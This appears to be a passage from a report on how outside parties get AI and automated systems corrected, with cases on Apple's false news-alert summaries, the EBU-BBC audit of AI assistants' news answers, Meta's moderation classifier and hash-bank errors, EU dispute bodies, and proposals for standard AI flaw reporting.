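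A hospital could reduce an AI system's authority instead of suspending it entirely. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of authority for clinical AI, from supplying information to managing care on its own. If the conditions that justified one level no longer hold, the hospital could move the system to a lower one. For example, software that had been placing certain orders by itself would go back to preparing them for a clinician to approve. This would preserve some of the software's benefit, but the clinician would have to catch its errors, which is difficult. Liu and Liu say the scheme still needs independent evaluation, including of its effects on care.

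Nobody has settled which measurements should trigger any of these steps. El Arab and colleagues leave this question to future research, along with how to check a model when the right answers arrive late or for only a few patients. Past problems are one source of ideas. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that an NHS trust developed partly from cases in which clinicians and fracture-detection software disagreed. The trust has since used the checklist in other projects, but the checklist's developers don't treat that early use as validation.

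### How common are these arrangements?

Arrangements that let experts change the system they use may be rare. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of clinical AI deployments in which none of 12 studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing.

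Yesil doesn't name the review, and the article's claim that human oversight "vanishes" when software goes live goes further than the finding. A study can leave out an arrangement that exists, and doctors may keep checking individual outputs without any formal role in monitoring the system. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of deployments, finding no such arrangement in any of them would be compatible with up to about 22% of deployments having one. The Brussels hospital has one, with a team that reviews users' feedback every month and champions who vote on updates.

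Published guidance may be part of the reason. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks and found that none suggested involving clinicians in monitoring a system after its release. Hussein's team, which reviewed a different set of frameworks, did find recommendations to include clinical experts at every stage. A hospital could therefore follow many published frameworks closely and still give the clinicians who see a system's errors every day no say in what to change.

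## Getting an outside company to correct its system

The hospital in Brussels could reject a model update because it ran the model itself, and Wikipedia's editors could stop a trial because the site depends on their work. A newsroom has no such power when a phone company's software garbles its headlines. It didn't choose the software, and it has no contract with the company and no access to a log of what readers saw. The company usually has no duty to answer a complaint. Paying customers can struggle too, like the radiologists whose vendor never set up a way to send feedback, but they can at least threaten to stop paying.

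Outsiders need some other way to make a company act. They can complain in public, or pool their evidence so the company can't dismiss it as a few odd cases. Sometimes they can go to a body whose rulings the company has promised to follow, or rely on a law that requires the company to respond.

### The BBC and Apple's false headlines

In December 2024, days after Apple launched its AI features in the UK, an iPhone alert made it look as if BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of a US health insurer, had shot himself. He had not; Apple's software had grouped several notifications and summarised them wrongly. The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem, and Apple declined to comment.

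BBC editors could see at once that the summary was wrong because they knew what they had published, but finding out how often this happened was much harder. The software developer Simon Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries (Willison (2024)). If so, the BBC had no central record to ask for and depended on readers to send screenshots. Willison also relayed a report of a similar mistake with a New York Times headline, in which an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". The fault therefore affected more than one publisher, but nobody outside Apple could say what share of summaries were false.

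According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond to the complaint until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. This would not show readers whether a summary was true, and critics said it didn't go far enough.

In mid-January 2025, about five weeks after the complaint, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It called them "temporarily unavailable" and promised improvements in a later update (Silicon Republic, 2025). Apple kept summaries for other apps and showed them in italics. It didn't publicly credit the BBC's complaint, though a BBC spokesperson quoted in The A.V. Club's *Apple Intelligence will stop summarizing news notifications (for now)* was pleased that the company had "listened to our concerns".

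The suspension lasted until September 2025, when Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26. Users now had to opt in, and Apple warned that a summary might change the meaning of a headline. Apple published no error rates for either version, so newsrooms can't tell how much the software improved.

### How AI assistants answer questions about the news

A few screenshots embarrassed Apple, but they couldn't show how common the errors were. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC measured errors in a different kind of product, AI assistants. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and collected the answers.

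Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that weren't in its source. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some kind in 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
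|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the average a good deal. The other three together had significant issues in about 34% of their answers.

Sourcing issues included answers that gave no source or cited one that didn't support the claim. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as reporting. Its link for the programme led to a video from the British newspaper the Telegraph, which contained none of the information in the answer. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant issues with those quotations.

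Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of the assistants' answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had particular trouble with stories that changed quickly. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions chosen by individual broadcasters.

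There are two reasons to treat the 45% with some care. Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Most people don't add such an instruction, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The graders also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. But many of the errors, such as naming the wrong pope, don't depend on the graders' opinions.

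### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier, which allows a rough comparison. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that fall is about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. The earlier test used paid versions of three of the assistants and the later one used free versions, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

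These figures don't show that the BBC's criticism caused the improvement. AI companies replace their models often and for many reasons, so an outsider who sees fewer errors can't tell whether the company acted on the complaint or a new model happened to do better.

The companies said little publicly about the findings. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reported that Reuters had asked them for comment. Reuters' own story relied on earlier statements, such as Google's that it welcomes feedback on Gemini. The broadcasters had published a toolkit to make their evidence easy to use, with a detailed list of error types and a description of a good answer. They also asked the companies to publish their own results for each language and market.

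Keeping up pressure on a company requires repeating the measurements. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis and was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability at an event in Geneva. By then the companies had replaced the models that had been tested.

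Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Daily repetition can reveal answers that change from day to day, which a single round of testing would miss. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes reliable answers to many questions, but also outdated facts, and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. Neither used the EBU's questions or grading, so they can't show whether the 45% has gone up or down.

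### The breast cancer post and the classifier

Users of Facebook and Instagram can sometimes take a complaint to the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of both platforms, created and funds. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a particular post, but it only has to reply to the Board's wider recommendations.

One of the Oversight Board's first cases began in October 2020, when a Brazilian Instagram user posted a picture showing symptoms of breast cancer, with captions in Portuguese. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples. Meta, then called Facebook, allowed this in posts about breast cancer, but a classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" on the image.

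After the Board took the case, the company restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed, partly because the awareness campaign had ended by then and because it wanted to examine how the company used automation. If the Board had accepted that argument, the company could have avoided a review of its classifier in any case by restoring the post.

In January 2021, the Oversight Board recommended that the company get better at detecting text on images, and the company deployed changes that July. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that from 25 February to 27 March 2023, the improved text detection sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the old system would have removed. A new classifier for health content did the same for another 1,000 posts between 21 March and 18 April, according to the Board's *Q1 2023 Transparency Report*.

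The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) adds these figures to get 3,500 posts over two 30-day periods, though the second period was 28 days and overlapped the first by a week. The figures come from Meta and count posts sent to a reviewer, who may have removed some of them. They also don't measure how many breast cancer posts the software was still removing by mistake. Even so, few outside complaints have led to a classifier change with any published measure of its effect.

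After the change, Meta still wrongly removed another 15 posts about breast cancer in October and November 2024, including six with illustrations of symptoms, and restored them only after the Board raised them. The owners of these posts had all appealed as far as the Board, so the cases are weak evidence of the overall error rate. In a second recommendation from 2021, the Board had asked Meta to continuously check a representative sample of automated removals, which could have provided that rate. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concluded that Meta had never addressed this recommendation. Meta also declined to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity decisions, saying that people already review most of these appeals unless it is short of staff.

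### One cartoon and 215 appeals

In the second case, Meta could correct the error by deleting one entry from a list, without changing a model. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that mocked the national police crest by showing officers beating someone. Meta removed the cartoon 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how this happened.

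1. Meta's reviewers mistakenly added the cartoon to a *matching bank*, a collection of images that break its rules. This bank was for criminal organisations, and two reviewers had to agree before an image went in.
2. Software turned the image into a *hash*, a string of data that identifies it.
3. The software looked for matches among posts on the platform and removed them.
4. When a user appealed, a reviewer looked at that user's post and usually restored it.
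5. The hash stayed in the bank, so other copies of the cartoon kept coming down.

Users appealed 215 removals and won 210 times. In each successful appeal, a reviewer correctly overrode the software for that one case, but the entry that caused the removals remained. The Colombian user's appeal failed, apparently as one of the other five. This was lucky for everyone else, because the Board hears only from people who have lost their appeal to Meta, and the 210 users who won could not have taken the problem to it.

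Taken together, even a handful of the appeals would have been strong evidence. Suppose reviewers mistakenly restore a correctly banned image 30% of the time, and Meta re-examines any banked image once at least four of its first five appeals have succeeded. A correctly banned image would meet that test about 3% of the time:

$$5(0.3)^4(0.7)+(0.3)^5\approx0.03.$$

An image whose appeals succeed 98% of the time would meet the test in more than 99% of cases. This assumes that reviewers judge each appeal independently, which they may not if they share a misunderstanding of the rules. The test would also miss a wrongly banned image if nobody appeals.

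Meta counted the appeals. The successful ones triggered an alert to its engineers around the time it removed the user's post, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. It was unclear whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing it. The Board therefore asked Meta to limit the time between an alert and a decision, and to re-examine images with many successful appeals.

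In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed in part. It said some teams already used an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on an image after a small number of successful appeals. For some established image banks, staff remove images with many appeals within 48 hours. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the figures would be confusing without context. It also barred the Board from revealing how many copies of the cartoon Meta had removed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta now corrects similar mistakes faster.

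Little is public about what Meta's paid moderators can do when they see the same software error repeatedly. Their decisions on appeals are included in the counts that trigger an alert, and Meta measures how accurately they choose images for the banks. But the safeguards Meta described to the Board do not include a way for moderators to report that an image should be removed from a bank. A paid moderator who keeps having to restore the cartoon may not be able to fix the cause, whereas a Reddit volunteer who found a bad AutoModerator rule could edit it.

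### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people who think a platform wrongly removed content or wrongly left it up can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform has to engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of these bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre, set up with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board (Stanford Center for Internet and Society), made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It reviewed the disputed content in 2,907 of them and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of those (59%). In the other 7,378 decisions, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default.

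Users won 88% of the time if defaults are counted, but a default doesn't show whether the platform was wrong. Among the decisions it reviewed, the Centre disagreed with 63% of those to leave content up, 52% of those to remove it and 35% of those to suspend an account. These aren't error rates for the platforms' software, because people choose which disputes to bring and the figures don't separate a classifier's decisions from a person's.

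Winning a dispute often doesn't change what the platform does. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights had recommended in about 90% of cases, but Meta did so in about 13%. The paper's authors all work for either User Rights or a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. The Appeals Centre still doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions.

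Public criticism may have helped a little. In October 2025, the Appeals Centre criticised YouTube for failing to cooperate, and YouTube replied that the Centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards for users' data (The Sun Malaysia). YouTube later sent its first pieces of content for review.

Eder and colleagues hope that platforms will use the decisions to adjust their automated systems, but they give no example of a platform that has done so. Platforms already have far more evidence from their own internal appeals. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million decisions this way over two years and that the platforms overturned about 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents the nearly 50 million reversals as a success for users. They were a success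 for the people concerned, as were 210 of the cartoon appeals, but the number of reversals can't show whether platforms used them to find the faults behind the mistakes.

### A standard way to report flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in a general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, may not know whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose to borrow from software security, where companies have long accepted reports from outsiders and sometimes paid for them. Their proposal has three parts:

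1. Testers would use a standard report that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and explains who might be affected. They would also follow agreed rules of conduct.
2. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and give testers a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.
3. A coordinating centre would pass each report to all the companies and other organisations it might concern.

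The wrong answers about the pope show why the third part could be useful. Three companies' assistants made the same mistake, and a broadcaster's complaint to OpenAI would not have corrected Copilot or Gemini. Professionals who aren't engineers would probably benefit most from a standard form, because it would tell them which details to save before the evidence disappears.

The comparison with software security is imperfect. A security hole is usually there or not, and a company can patch it and test the patch. A model may give a wrong answer one time in five, so testers would need to state on the form how many times they tried and how many answers were wrong. Companies might also receive more reports than they could read, particularly now that AI can write them. A clear form would make reports easier to sort but could encourage people to send more.

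A safe harbour also has risks, since someone trying to misuse a system could claim to be testing it. Publishing a method for getting past one system's safeguards may help people attack other systems. Conditions on testers' behaviour and a delay before publication reduce both risks, but a company could use a long delay to hide an embarrassing flaw.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopts part of the idea. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet conditions such as not misusing private data, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, and Meta refused. However, the promise is part of the Code's rules on the most serious risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, so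 it offers little to a journalist who wants an assistant to stop inventing quotations.

Full Fact notes that the head of Microsoft AI recently told the BBC there was broad agreement that independent auditors should have access to AI companies' systems. Those auditors would still need a way to hear from the people who run into errors.

### Evidence, leverage and time

| Case | Evidence | Leverage | Time to a change | Did the change last? |
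|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's news summaries | A few false headlines | Publicity | About five weeks after the complaint | Until September 2025, when the summaries returned with a warning |
| Assistants' news answers | 2,709 graded answers | Publicity and calls for regulation | No change traced to the study | Unknown |
| Breast cancer images | One wrongly removed post | Binding ruling on the post, advice on the software | About six months after the ruling | Still working in 2023, but similar errors in late 2024 |
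| Police cartoon | 210 successful appeals out of 215 | The Board's decision to take the case | About a month after the user's post came down | Cartoon restored, but no published error rates for the banks |
| EU dispute bodies | Thousands of decisions on single cases | A legal duty to engage but not to comply | 65 days on average for a decision at the Appeals Centre | Varies by platform, with no known effect on the software |

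More evidence did not bring faster change. Apple acted within weeks on a few screenshots, while the largest study has led to no known correction. Much of the difference is probably due to how easily each company could act. Apple could switch off an optional feature for one category of apps and keep it for the rest, without finding out why the model made mistakes. Google can't easily stop Gemini from answering questions about current events, and making the answers reliable is much harder than switching off a summary.

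The Board's binding power covered only individual posts, not the software, and Meta restored both posts before the Board ruled. Meta changed the classifier because of a recommendation it was free to refuse, as it refused others. But the Board could ask Meta questions, publish the answers and return to the subject years later. The BBC could publish and return to the subject, but it couldn't question Apple in the same way. Without figures from Apple, it couldn't find out how many BBC headlines the software was still getting wrong.
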